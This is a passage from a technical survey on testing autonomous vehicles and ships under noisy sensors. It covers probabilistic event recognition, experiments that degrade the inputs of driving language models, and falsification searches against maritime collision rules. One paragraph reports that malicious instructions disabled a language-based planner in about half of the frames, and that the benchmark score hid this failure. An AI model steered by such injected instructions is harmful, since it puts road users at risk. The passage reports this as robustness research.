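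Tiger and Heintz had already proposed making such checks a condition for flying. In their example, a drone may cross a roof only if it can estimate its current position to within 1 m with 99% probability and predict its position three seconds ahead to within 1 m with 95% probability. Its earlier predictions must also agree sufficiently with its later observations.

A stream can also stop altogether. The thesis *Robust Stream Reasoning Under Uncertainty* describes how the DyKnow-ROS software rebuilds the stream it needs when the available sources change, and demonstrates the procedure on a small humanoid robot.

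### From momentary events to lasting situations

Many rules concern situations that last, such as two ships lying alongside each other at sea, while the data consist of momentary events, such as "ship A has stopped". The Event Calculus is a logical language that connects the two. An engineer writes rules that specify which events start a situation and which end it. A situation holds at time t if an event started it before t and no event has ended it since. Logicians call this persistence the law of inertia.

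*Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (2015) presents RTEC, which applies the Event Calculus to live streams. RTEC considers only the events in a recent time window and stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. The windows can overlap, so messages that arrive late can still be included.

RTEC treats every event as certain, so one error can have a lasting effect. If a receiver misses the message that a ship has started moving again, the law of inertia keeps the ship "stopped" until some other event ends that state.

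Prob-EC attaches a probability to each event. Mantenoglou (2024), in *Reasoning over Complex Temporal Specifications and Noisy Data Streams*, explains it with two people in a surveillance video. The software thinks that Mike is walking with probability 0.7 and Sarah with probability 0.46. They are close together and face the same way, so the probability that they start to walk together is 0.7 × 0.46 ≈ 0.32. Until the next relevant event, this value stays constant. When further evidence arrives, the probability p of the situation changes as follows:

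- After a possible start with probability a, p becomes p + a − pa.
- After a possible end with probability b, p becomes p(1 − b).

If frame 21 contains another possible start, with probability 0.1, p rises from 0.32 to 0.39. A possible end with probability 0.5 would then lower p to 0.19. Only the latest value of p has to stay in memory.

### Bridging a gap in the detections

An engineer sets a probability threshold, such as 0.5, to obtain a verdict from Prob-EC. A brief sensor fault can then make one situation appear as two. The Probabilistic Interval-based Event Calculus (PIEC) avoids this by looking for periods in which the average probability reaches the threshold. It keeps only those not contained in a longer qualifying period.

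Mantenoglou gives an example of ten moments with probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, checking each moment separately accepts moments 2 to 4 and 9 to 10. PIEC finds the periods 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 8 to 10. Where periods overlap, it selects the one with the higher average, here 2 to 6.

PIEC finds these periods by subtracting the threshold from every probability and keeping a running total. A period qualifies if the total at its end is at least as high as it was just before the period began. But PIEC needs the whole record, so on a live stream it would have to start again with every new reading.

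The online version, oPIEC, stores only the moments that could still be the start of a future period. A moment qualifies if the running total just before it was lower than it was before any earlier moment. Otherwise, some earlier start would always give a longer period. In the example, oPIEC stores only moments 1, 2, 8 and 9. Mantenoglou proves that oPIEC finds the same periods as PIEC.

The list of possible starts can still grow without limit, so two further versions cap its length. One uses typical durations from training data to drop starts that are too old, and the other discards moments without duration data. In one video test with the list capped at five moments, PIEC placed a meeting in frames 17,492 to 18,881. The version with duration data was off by three frames at the start and two at the end, while the simpler version placed the meeting 359 frames too early.

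### Video and ship-tracking tests

The video tests used CAVIAR, a set of 28 staged videos with 26,419 frames in which actors walk, meet and fight. People had labelled the short actions and the lasting situations. An earlier research team had added two levels of noise. At the "smooth" level, the team gave each short action a random probability. At the "strong" level, it also gave probabilities to positions and directions and inserted actions that had never happened.

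The tests measured accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct detections, FP false detections and FN missed ones. A perfect score is 1. Mantenoglou compared oPIEC, in the version with duration data, with the human labels and with two systems that judge each moment separately. SEC is another probabilistic form of the Event Calculus, and OSLα learns its rules from labelled examples.

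oPIEC scored higher than SEC on meetings with strong noise and on fights with both levels of noise. It also improved on OSLα for meetings in the original videos, without added noise. Mantenoglou presents the scores as curves. The scale runs from 0.7 to 0.9 for meetings with strong noise and for fights with smooth noise, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 for fights with strong noise. The better method therefore still made many errors in the hardest test.

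Mantenoglou chose the thresholds that gave the best results, in one case 90% for SEC and 50% for oPIEC. An operator has to fix the threshold before knowing the results, so performance in use could be worse.

The ship data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position and speed. They contain 18 million signals from about 5,000 ships near Brest in France, sent between October 2015 and March 2016. Software had already converted the signals into events such as "stopped" or "close to another vessel". The task was to detect tugging and rendezvous, in which ships meet at sea, possibly to transfer goods.

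To simulate noise, Mantenoglou gave each item a probability that falls with the ship's distance x from the nearest base station:

P(x) = 1 − x/(x + c) = c/(x + c).

The constant c was 10,000 for smooth noise and 5,000 for strong noise, so at a distance of 10,000 the probabilities were 50% and 33%, respectively. With room for 50 time points, oPIEC reproduced PIEC's rendezvous periods almost perfectly. For tugging, the version with duration data clearly outperformed the simpler one.

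These scores measure agreement with PIEC, not with what the ships did. If PIEC wrongly reported a rendezvous between two fishing boats, oPIEC would score well by reporting it too. The noise also lowered the confidence in the recorded positions without changing the positions themselves. The test therefore shows that oPIEC can save memory while producing results close to PIEC's, but not how well it handles wrong positions.

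### Running times

Mantenoglou used a desktop computer to measure how long oPIEC and PIEC took to find rendezvous periods under strong noise. oPIEC could store 50 time points, and PIEC started again after each new time point.

| Moments in the stream | PIEC | oPIEC with duration data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.92 s | 0.09 s |
| 2,000 | 7.53 s | 0.19 s |
| 4,000 | 29.76 s | 0.39 s |
| 8,000 | 134.63 s | 0.72 s |

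When the stream doubles in length, PIEC takes about four times as long and oPIEC about twice as long. Storing 400 moments instead of 50 raised oPIEC's time for the longest stream to 4.79 seconds.

The table leaves out Prob-EC's calculation of the probabilities, which is by far the slower step. In a separate video test that timed both steps, finding the periods took only about 0.2% of the total time. Prob-EC was still much faster than its competitors, because it updates the previous probability while SEC recalculates everything for each moment. SEC needed more than five hours for a stream of 1,024 events, and PEC, a third probabilistic version of the Event Calculus, needed more than five hours for 256.

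### Lost doubt, false confidence and late warnings

Applying a probability threshold too early discards information about uncertainty. Suppose a rule has three independent conditions, each 60% probable. If a program treats each condition as true because it exceeds 50%, the conclusion appears certain, although its probability is only 22%. Prob-EC avoids this error by applying the threshold after the rules. P-MTL applies it before the logical "and", so ten independent conditions that are each 96% probable all pass a 95% threshold, even though the chance that all ten are true is 66%. The engineer can reduce the problem by querying the probability of the combined statement, if the software can calculate it.

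The ship test also lost some information about uncertainty before the reasoning began. When software reports that a ship has entered a fishing area, the event does not record whether the ship was 10 m or 5 km inside the boundary.

A program becomes overconfident when it treats related errors as independent. If a shadow looks like the start of a meeting with probability 0.1 in each of 30 frames, Prob-EC's formula raises the probability of a meeting to 96%. But if the same shadow caused all 30 detections, they are hardly better evidence than one. Filters that assume independent errors become overconfident in the same way when the errors are related. The altitude experiment used independent sensor noise, so it did not test this case.

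Combining evidence over time can also delay a warning. With a probability of 0.1 per frame, Prob-EC needs seven frames to exceed 50%, even if the danger is real from the first. PIEC can react to a single strong detection, but it may keep the alarm on too long. If the probability is 1 for 100 frames and then 0, a threshold of 50% allows a period of 200 frames. PIEC may also recognise a period only in retrospect. In the ten-moment example, moment 8 has a probability of 0 and becomes part of a situation only because of the readings at moments 9 and 10. Late recognition is acceptable in a search for illegal transfers at sea, but a ship that has to avoid a collision needs the warning at once.

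Two results from 2026 are relevant to these weaknesses. The extended version of RLola does not assume independence, but it was not tested on the drone, video or ship data, so its tests do not show which approach would raise fewer false alarms. DPNL can stop a probability calculation early and return certified bounds, which might shorten the slow step in Prob-EC. A monitor would then have to carry those bounds from frame to frame, and they could widen as the stream continues.

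## Experiments that degrade the sensors of driving models

The proofs for driving networks cover changes smaller than one brightness step of an ordinary camera. Fog, glare and darkness change an image far more, so researchers study them by experiment. They run a driving model on a recorded scene twice, once with the original images and once with degraded copies, and change nothing else. Then they compare the two planned paths, the collisions those paths would cause and any explanations the model generates. Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning the model's output does not affect the rest of the recording.

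### Eight perturbations of one model

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters from NVIDIA, which employs both researchers. The model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes a short explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane", and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points, one for each tenth of a second.

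The experiments used 1,996 recorded drives and eight perturbations, about 18,000 runs in total. Four perturbations add random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation σ between 10 and 70. Two change the brightness, and two simulate fog with a visibility of about 500 m or 100 m. Path error is the average distance between the planned points and the car's recorded positions. It was 2.00 m with clean images, compared with 6.32 m for a prediction that the car continues straight ahead at constant speed.

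| Perturbation | Added path error | Explanations changed | Path deviation above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
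| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Even the strongest noise increased the path error by only 15%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the four noise levels and estimate that every 10 units of σ add about 0.05 m to the error. This rule of thumb underestimates the effect of strong noise, since the error rose by 0.15 m from σ = 50 to σ = 70, not the predicted 0.10 m. Without added noise, the model's error was lowest when it followed other vehicles, at 1.75 m, but noise increased that error by up to 0.34 m, one of the largest increases for any type of scene.

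The last column of the table gives the degraded path's deviation from the clean path instead of from the recorded drive. This deviation averaged 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 m when it changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a stable explanation indicates a reliable path.

### How far the paths moved

A car that moved 21.8 m sideways would cross several lanes, but this figure is not a distance on the road. It combines the deviations of all 64 points into one norm,

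‖clean path − degraded path‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₆₄²),

where eᵢ is the distance between the two versions of point i. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives the root-mean-square deviation per point, which is about 2.7 m when the explanation changed and 0.5 m when it did not.

The path errors confirm this reading. The clean path is on average 2.0 m from the recorded positions and the degraded path 2.1 m, so the two paths can be at most 4.1 m apart on average. The deviation, which averages 10.2 m over all scenes and perturbations, therefore cannot be the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths.

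The 5 m threshold also corresponds to only about 0.6 m per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count every deviation above the threshold as an unsafe event and describe a deviation of this size as enough to leave several lanes at highway speed. However, a car can reach the threshold without leaving its lane if it brakes very gently and is 1.5 km/h slower and 1.4 m behind its original plan after 6.4 seconds.

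A deviation also does not necessarily make the path worse. Under the strongest noise, 71% of paths exceeded the threshold, but the average error rose by only 0.30 m, so many paths must have moved from one slightly wrong position to another or closer to the recorded drive. The path error is measured against a recorded driver who did not see the artificial fog, so a model that sensibly slows down in fog scores worse than one that keeps its speed.

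### Rewording and random sampling

The test counts an explanation as changed if even one word differs. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, few of these changes are harmless rewording, because 98.9% of the changed explanations contain a different action word or refer to a different object. This evidence is weaker if they count "the car ahead" and "the lead vehicle" as different objects. A graded measure of similarity in meaning was about as strongly related to the path deviation as the exact comparison was.

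Chance is hard to exclude as a cause of differences between runs with clean and noisy images, because Alpamayo R1 picks each word partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj restart the random number generator from the same seed before each run and argue that random variation therefore does not affect the comparison. A fixed seed makes each run repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still change a word. For example, suppose the model writes "keep" if the probability of that word is higher than a random number, and that number is 0.500. If noise lowers the probability from 0.501 to 0.499, the model writes another word, and the rest of the sentence may change with it. Alpamayo R1 also uses random numbers to generate the path. If they come from the same sequence as those for the text, changing the explanation's length gives the path generator different numbers, which could move the path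 even if the noise in the image had no other effect.

The experiment did not measure such chance changes with a second run on clean images under a different seed, but two of its results suggest that they matter. With σ = 30, the path error was 2.07 m in the main experiment and 1.97 m in a later run, where it was lower than the error on clean images. This 0.10 m difference is larger than the effect of six of the eight perturbations. In a separate test of image filters, the deviation without a filter was between 21 and 24 m for all four perturbations, about twice the average in the main experiment. Random variation between runs could explain this large and nearly constant deviation, though a different selection of scenes might too.

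### Whether the explanation steers the path

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and path deviation, but this is across only eight averages, one for each perturbation. Stronger perturbations change more explanations and move more paths, so the averages would rise together even if explanations had no influence on paths. Across individual scenes, the correlation is 0.53. Using added path error instead of path deviation lowers the correlation across the eight averages to about 0.8. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as correlational.

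*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model's explanation influences the path it plans. The researchers kept the images the same, edited the explanation (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right") and let the model plan a new path. As a control, they reworded the explanation without changing its meaning. For Alpamayo R1, the most effective change of meaning moved the points of the path by an average of 0.48 m more than the rewording did. Two other ways of changing the meaning had an effect of 0.10 m or less. Replacing the camera images with blank ones moved the path by 3.24 m.

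The meaning of the explanation can therefore account for only a small part of the 2.7 m in *Lost in Fog*. More likely, degraded images affect the explanation and the path separately. The explanation could then still serve as a warning, but correcting it would not reliably correct the path.

Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo R1's explanation included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 59 of 121 cases. This comparison probably underestimates the agreement, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged paths in their road context and found that 74 of 100 matched the explanation. They tested a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, which matched in 71 of 155 cases under the simpler comparison. Their sample also included manoeuvres such as following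 another car, and they had removed incorrect explanations beforehand.

In another experiment, Priyadershi and Frtunikj suppressed the explanation by limiting the model's text to a single token (a word or part of a word). The average path error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. The model was more accurate when it wrote explanations, but they did not make it more robust to the strongest noise. Between clean images and σ = 70, the error increased by 0.22 m both with and without explanations.

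A model trained to write explanations may plan badly when its text is cut off, so the accuracy gain does not prove that the content of the explanation helps either. When Manalu and colleagues replaced the explanations of Alpamayo R1 with meaningless text of the same length, the path moved only 0.03 m more than after rewording, compared with 0.22 m more when they deleted the text. These figures measure movement, not accuracy, but they suggest that the model's path depends more on having some text in place than on most of what the text means.

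### Filtering the images

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard ways of cleaning up degraded images, such as smoothing and JPEG compression. The average path deviation was about 22 m, and these methods reduced it by 0.3 to 0.7 m. None of the reductions was statistically significant.

The average does not show how much the results differed between scenes. Filtering reduced the deviation by 9.8 m where it had been above 30 m, but increased it by 7.9 m where it had been below 10 m. The paper suggests that smoothing harms images with little damage, and it recommends filters that adapt to the severity of the degradation. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern even if the filter had no effect. If chance contributes to the deviation, scenes with an unusually large or small deviation in one run will tend to be closer to the average in the next.

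### A changed explanation as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested how well a change in the explanation works as an alarm for path deviations above 5 m. The alarm went off in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons, and 83% of these alarms were correct. It missed 35% of the roughly 7,000 deviations of that size.

It worked better under mild perturbations. At σ = 10, it detected 79% of the large deviations and gave a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. At σ = 70, it detected 63% and gave a false alarm in 27% of the other cases. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that under strong noise the model produces common phrases that no longer depend on the image. They also found that the explanations sounded equally confident with clean and degraded images.

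A car in real fog has no clean image to compare against, so this alarm cannot work on the road in its present form. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next or training a small program to recognise unreliable ones, but have tested neither. Alpamayo R1 also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor, longer than the 6.4 seconds its path covers.

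Yu and colleagues compare each explanation with the path planned from the same image, so they do not need a clean image. They examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes without added degradation. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something that was not there. For 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, the planned path did not match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

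Automatic checks for such mismatches reached F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62 when given only the coordinates of the path, and 0.65 to 0.82 when also given its position relative to the lane. A mismatch is a useful warning sign, but the check relies on the explanation being right, and a third of the explanations were wrong even in good visibility.

### Collision rates and relative scores

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025, *RoboDriveVLM*) tested planners with and without a language model under six image perturbations: darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. They also degraded the lidar data (laser range measurements) for planners that used lidar. For each planner, they calculated how often its path would hit something within three seconds and divided this by the rate with clean images. They concluded that language-based planners are more robust to degraded sensors.

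The table gives the average of their collision rates over the six perturbations. UniAD and VAD are the two planners without a language model.

| Planner | Clean collision rate | Average rate when degraded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.65% | 5.0 |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.52% | 2.4 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.45% | 1.6 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.56% | 1.0 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.25% | 1.4 |
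| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.14% | 0.18% | 1.3 |

As with a detector's relative loss, a planner with a poor clean score can look robust because it has less performance to lose. OpenEMMA had the best ratio, but VAD had fewer collisions in both columns. In darkness, UniAD collided less often than OpenEMMA (0.35% of cases against 0.55%), although UniAD's rate was 2.7 times its clean rate and OpenEMMA's was slightly below its clean rate. Liao and colleagues attribute OpenEMMA's low ratio to its high clean rate. UniAD's ratio is uncertain because its clean rate of 0.13% corresponds to only about seven of the 5,689 test frames.

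Liao and colleagues' own model, RoboDriveVLM, provides better evidence for their conclusion, since it had fewer collisions than UniAD and VAD under every perturbation. But the planners also differ in their other inputs and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language model. OpenEMMA receives only one image, along with the car's speed and steering over the past five seconds. Its path error was between 1.08 and 1.10 m under all six perturbations, perhaps because it relied mainly on past motion and made little use of the image.

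The language-based planners were vulnerable to errors in their written instructions. When Liao and colleagues deleted words from the instructions, the collision rate of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose from 0.18% to 1.10%. A malicious instruction caused the version with all sensors to produce no usable path in 2,916 frames, about half the total. The collision rate excludes such frames, so the researchers divide the rate under attack by the normal rate and multiply the result by one plus the share of unusable outputs. This penalty was too small to reveal the failure because the collision rate in the remaining frames was lower than with the normal instructions. The final score was 101%, practically the same as with no attack.

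### Answers and confidence on degraded images

Some benchmarks test models with questions about a driving scene instead of having them plan a path. DriveBench, introduced in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025), contains 20,498 question-answer pairs and 17 test settings, including one with no image. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, so a model that always gives this answer would get that score in any weather.

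*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with one track built on DriveBench. The winning team scored 63.4% in the first phase and 60.4% in the second, and the organisers' baseline model scored 42.5% and 43.7%. The two phases used different questions and did not compare clean with degraded images, so the changes in score do not measure robustness. The second phase included questions about the degradation itself. The baseline model answered 82% of these correctly and the winner all of them, so some models can recognise a degraded image when asked. Without such a question, Alpamayo R1's explanations in *Lost in Fog* did not indicate that the images were degraded.

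*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, on four sets of questions under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, which also require knowledge of driving, no perturbation reduced any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On questions about the objects in a scene, glare reduced the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%.

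Glare raised its calibration error on the same questions from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare, so it was no less certain even though it was wrong more often.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence is uninformative, as with the earlier detector that was 94% confident on every image. Mammen and colleagues therefore also measured how often an uncertainty score ranks a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one; guessing would give 50%. For DriveFusionQA, a model specialised in driving questions, this figure fell from 61.6% to 54.9% with glare, even though accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points and calibration error fell by 1.8.

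### Fragile or robust

*Lost in Fog* describes a language-based model, Alpamayo R1, as fragile, while Liao and colleagues describe such models as comparatively robust. Yet Alpamayo R1's path error under the strongest noise was 115% of its clean value, about the same as OpenEMMA's relative path error under the six perturbations. Alpamayo R1 looks fragile because *Lost in Fog* also counted changed explanations and compared the model's degraded path with its clean one, two measures that Liao and colleagues did not report.

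Dependence on past motion may make both models look more robust than they are. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) found that removing the record of past motion from Alpamayo 1.5 changed its planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In an open-loop test, this record comes from the original drive. If the driver had already started braking for a red light, the model can keep slowing down even if fog hides the light.

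### When the car's own decisions count

In a closed-loop test, the record of past motion reflects the model's own driving, so the original driver's reactions cannot help it. Cercola and colleagues ran such a test on Alpamayo 1.5, using normal images and adding a stationary car 40 m ahead in its lane. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have stopped the car in time. In the open-loop test on recorded drives, only 2.5% of the model's planned paths overlapped a stationary object, and most of those objects were parked at the kerb and did not require braking. The open-loop test therefore rarely included the situation in which the model failed.

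*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) applies the closed-loop method to degraded sensors in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives each route with a degraded camera, with degraded lidar and with both degraded. The degradation lasts for the whole route, so the effects of early mistakes can build up. The main score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions.

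Closed-loop scores can mislead as well. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark based on CARLA, and the time a car spends standing still. A car that stops because its sensors are degraded would therefore get a high comfort score. The benchmark's default controller can also replace the model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, which could hide the effect of a degraded camera.

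The same method would suit an automated ship. Researchers could simulate one encounter with normal radar and again with noise, an offset or missing echoes, then compare the stated reasons, rudder commands and passing distances. The ship-tracking experiment near Brest was open-loop, since the recorded ships could not respond to the software's conclusions. A closed-loop version would have to run for many minutes instead of 6.4 seconds, because ships turn and stop slowly. Its scoring would also have to reward slowing down in fog, which the COLREGs require.

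## Searching simulations for failures

A closed-loop simulation shows how one encounter develops under one set of sensor errors, but there are too many combinations to simulate them all. If five quantities, such as the other vessel's speed and the radar's offset, can each take 20 values, there are 3.2 million combinations, which would take about a year to simulate at ten seconds each. Falsification is an automated search for a combination that makes the system break its specification. It uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones, so it can sometimes find a failure within a few hundred runs.

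### The search loop

A falsification program works as follows:

1. It chooses a scenario and the errors to add, such as the starting positions of two ships and an offset in the radar.
2. It simulates the encounter, with the system reacting to the disturbed readings.
3. It computes the STL margin of the resulting behaviour.
4. It stops if the margin is negative or the budget of simulations has run out.
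5. Otherwise, it uses the margins so far to choose a case that should have a lower margin, and returns to step 2.

The program can run the system without any information about how it works internally. Search methods differ mainly in step 5. CMA-ES, which is widely used, draws a batch of cases from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by margin, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Simulated annealing changes one case at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it leave a region where small changes no longer lower the margin. Particle swarm optimisation moves each case in a group towards both its own best result so far and the group's best.

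All these methods work best when the margin falls gradually. For the self-braking car described earlier, the final gap shrinks by a metre for every metre the sensor overstates the distance to an obstacle, so the program tries larger offsets and soon finds a collision.

The automated ship is harder to test. Suppose another vessel would pass at 400 m, and the ship's turn increases this to 700 m. If the radar overstates the passing distance by 30, 60 or 90 m, the ship still turns, and its margin over the 500 m limit stays at +200 m. At an offset of 100 m, the estimate reaches 500 m, the ship holds its course, and the margin drops to −100 m. Because the margin is constant before this drop, a guided search has no advantage over random choice. The search could instead minimise the gap between the estimate and the 500 m limit, but it would then need access to the system's internal values.

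### Errors in the images or in the object list

A tester can add errors to the raw sensor data or to the list of objects that the perception software produces from them. Adding errors to the raw data requires a simulator that renders camera images and laser returns, degrades them and runs the real perception software on the result. The images must match the real camera's resolution and frame rate. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) also points to the computation needed to run large neural networks on every frame, which limits the number of cases that a search can try.

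Rendered images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which perception models did not transfer well between real and synthetic data. A failure in rendered fog might therefore not occur in real fog, and vice versa.

Piazzoni and colleagues recommend the second option. Let W be the true list of objects around the car. The sensors and perception software turn W into a perceived list, W + E, where E is the errors, and the driving software reacts to that list. A perception error model is a small program that takes W and returns an imitation of W + E, which removes the need to simulate the sensors.

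*CoPEM* (2022) describes how to build a perception error model. The designer separates the conditions that affect perception, such as whether an object is just in front of the car or farther away. Each condition has a detection model and a probability distribution for errors in an object's position and other properties. For each object, the program first uses the detection model to determine whether the car detects it. If it does, the program draws an error from the distribution and adds it to the object's true values.

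Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such models to nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using the open-source driving software Apollo. They then compared a camera, lidar and the two combined in three simulated urban scenarios. They argue that the usual accuracy scores for perception software do not measure safety. One common score divides the overlap between the detected and true outlines of an object by their combined area. If the detected outline of a 4 m long car is 1 m too far forward or back, the score is 0.6 either way. But a vehicle behind that car is in more danger if the car seems farther away than it is.

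A perception error model cannot reproduce errors that its designers left out. The handmade models in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) dealt only with the detection of other road users. According to another study that Piazzoni and colleagues cite, realistic images are unnecessary as long as the driving software receives errors with the same distribution as real ones. This condition is difficult to meet because rare errors are the hardest to measure. The method also needs an object list to alter, which a model such as Alpamayo R1 does not provide because it plans a path directly from images.

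The duration of an error matters as well. Suppose perception software misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, a detection gap of a second or more begins about once in 35 years. But if each miss has a 95% chance of continuing into the next frame, with the same 10% overall, such a gap begins about every half minute. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 m during a one-second gap. A model that draws the error for each frame independently would almost never produce a gap this long.

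In some of the models Piazzoni and colleagues review, each error depends on earlier ones. A falsification program can also search directly over the start and length of a gap, but this doesn't measure how often such gaps occur.

### Turning the COLREGs into formulas

To test a ship automatically, engineers also have to express the COLREGs as formulas. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, wrote STL requirements for a safe distance, completion of the mission and compliance with the COLREGs. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use three rules for a ship that must give way when it crosses another vessel's path, meets one head-on or overtakes one. All three have the same structure:

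always ( encounter lasts 60 s → turn of at least 20° within the next 75 s, and off the collision course within the next 150 s ).

An encounter requires a certain relative position and heading, and a risk of collision. Each ship has a circular protected zone with a 900 m radius, and there is a risk of collision if the zones would touch within seven minutes at the ships' current courses and speeds.

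The COLREGs require a noticeable manoeuvre but specify no angle, so the engineers chose the 20° minimum. In the simulation, a turn of 19° counts as a violation, and so does slowing down without turning, although the COLREGs also allow changes of speed. Someone who knows the COLREGs has to check whether a violation of the formula also violates the rules themselves.

The formula combines distances, angles and speeds, whose margins have different units. Müller and colleagues convert every margin to seconds by dividing it by the fastest rate at which that quantity can change. A distance margin of 600 m becomes 40 seconds at the top speed of 15 m/s, and an angle margin of 20° becomes 23 seconds at the fastest rate of turn. The scale therefore depends on the ship's physical limits rather than on an arbitrary choice of range.

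Müller and colleagues calculate two margins because a ship that never meets another vessel also satisfies the formula. The first margin measures how far the scenario is from an encounter, and the second measures how well the ship handles the encounter. The search lowers the first margin until an encounter occurs, then lowers the second.

With more than two vessels, the rules can conflict. A vessel must hold its course while another overtakes it, but may have to give way to a third at the same time. A search would then report a violation whatever the vessel did, so Müller and colleagues limit their scenarios to two vessels.

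### Training a planner on its own failures

Müller and colleagues use the failures to train a ship's planner by reinforcement learning. Their simulator describes each ship by its position, heading, speed and rate of turn, and runs for 80 steps of 15 seconds. The search chooses the other ship's acceleration and turning at each step, which makes 160 numbers in total. The other ship must also obey the rules, so it cannot cause a violation by maneuvering recklessly.

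In each round of training, the program searches for 16 new scenarios, using up to 320 simulations for each. The planner then trains on scenarios from a pool of the latest 1,024. Müller and colleagues compared a baseline planner, trained on random scenarios, with planners whose training used CMA-ES, particle swarm optimisation or simulated annealing to search for failures. They trained each type ten times and tested it on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the searches.

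| Result | Baseline | Planners trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Rules obeyed in those encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Rules obeyed in all random scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Destination reached in random scenarios | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Rules obeyed in encounters from the searches | 35.9% | at least 71.7% |
| Rules obeyed in all scenarios from the searches | 57.6% | at least 86.7% |

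Training on failures improved the planners' behaviour in encounters but also led them into more encounters. Over all random scenarios, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, a drop smaller than the typical spread of about one percentage point between training runs. The benefit was much clearer in the difficult scenarios, but these came from the training pools of the planners that had learned from failures, so those planners had practised on similar cases.

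The improved planners also reached their destination much less often. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal. Part of the loss might be avoidable, since they tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the other planners.

The experiment tests the planner against difficult traffic but not against sensor error, because the planner receives the other ship's distance, direction and speed directly from the simulator. A search for failures caused by radar error would also have to add errors to these values.

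### The smallest deviation that breaks a rule

A large enough error will defeat almost any controller, so a failure tells an engineer more if it needs only a small one. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore look for the smallest change in a system's parameters that can break an STL rule. Let δ₀ be the normal parameters and δ the altered ones. The task is to

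minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ such that the lowest margin under δ is negative.

This takes two nested searches. The outer one chooses a deviation, such as a heavier car, and the inner one looks for the system's worst behaviour under that deviation. The inner search continues after it finds a violation, because the size of the violation helps the outer search choose its next deviation.

Zhang and colleagues assembled eight systems from three simulation packages (OpenAI Gym, PyBullet and Simulink) and tested all but a lane-keeping system, which needed too much computing time. In the main experiment, they varied two parameters and ran CMA-ES and random search three times each for every controller, testing 100 deviations per run.

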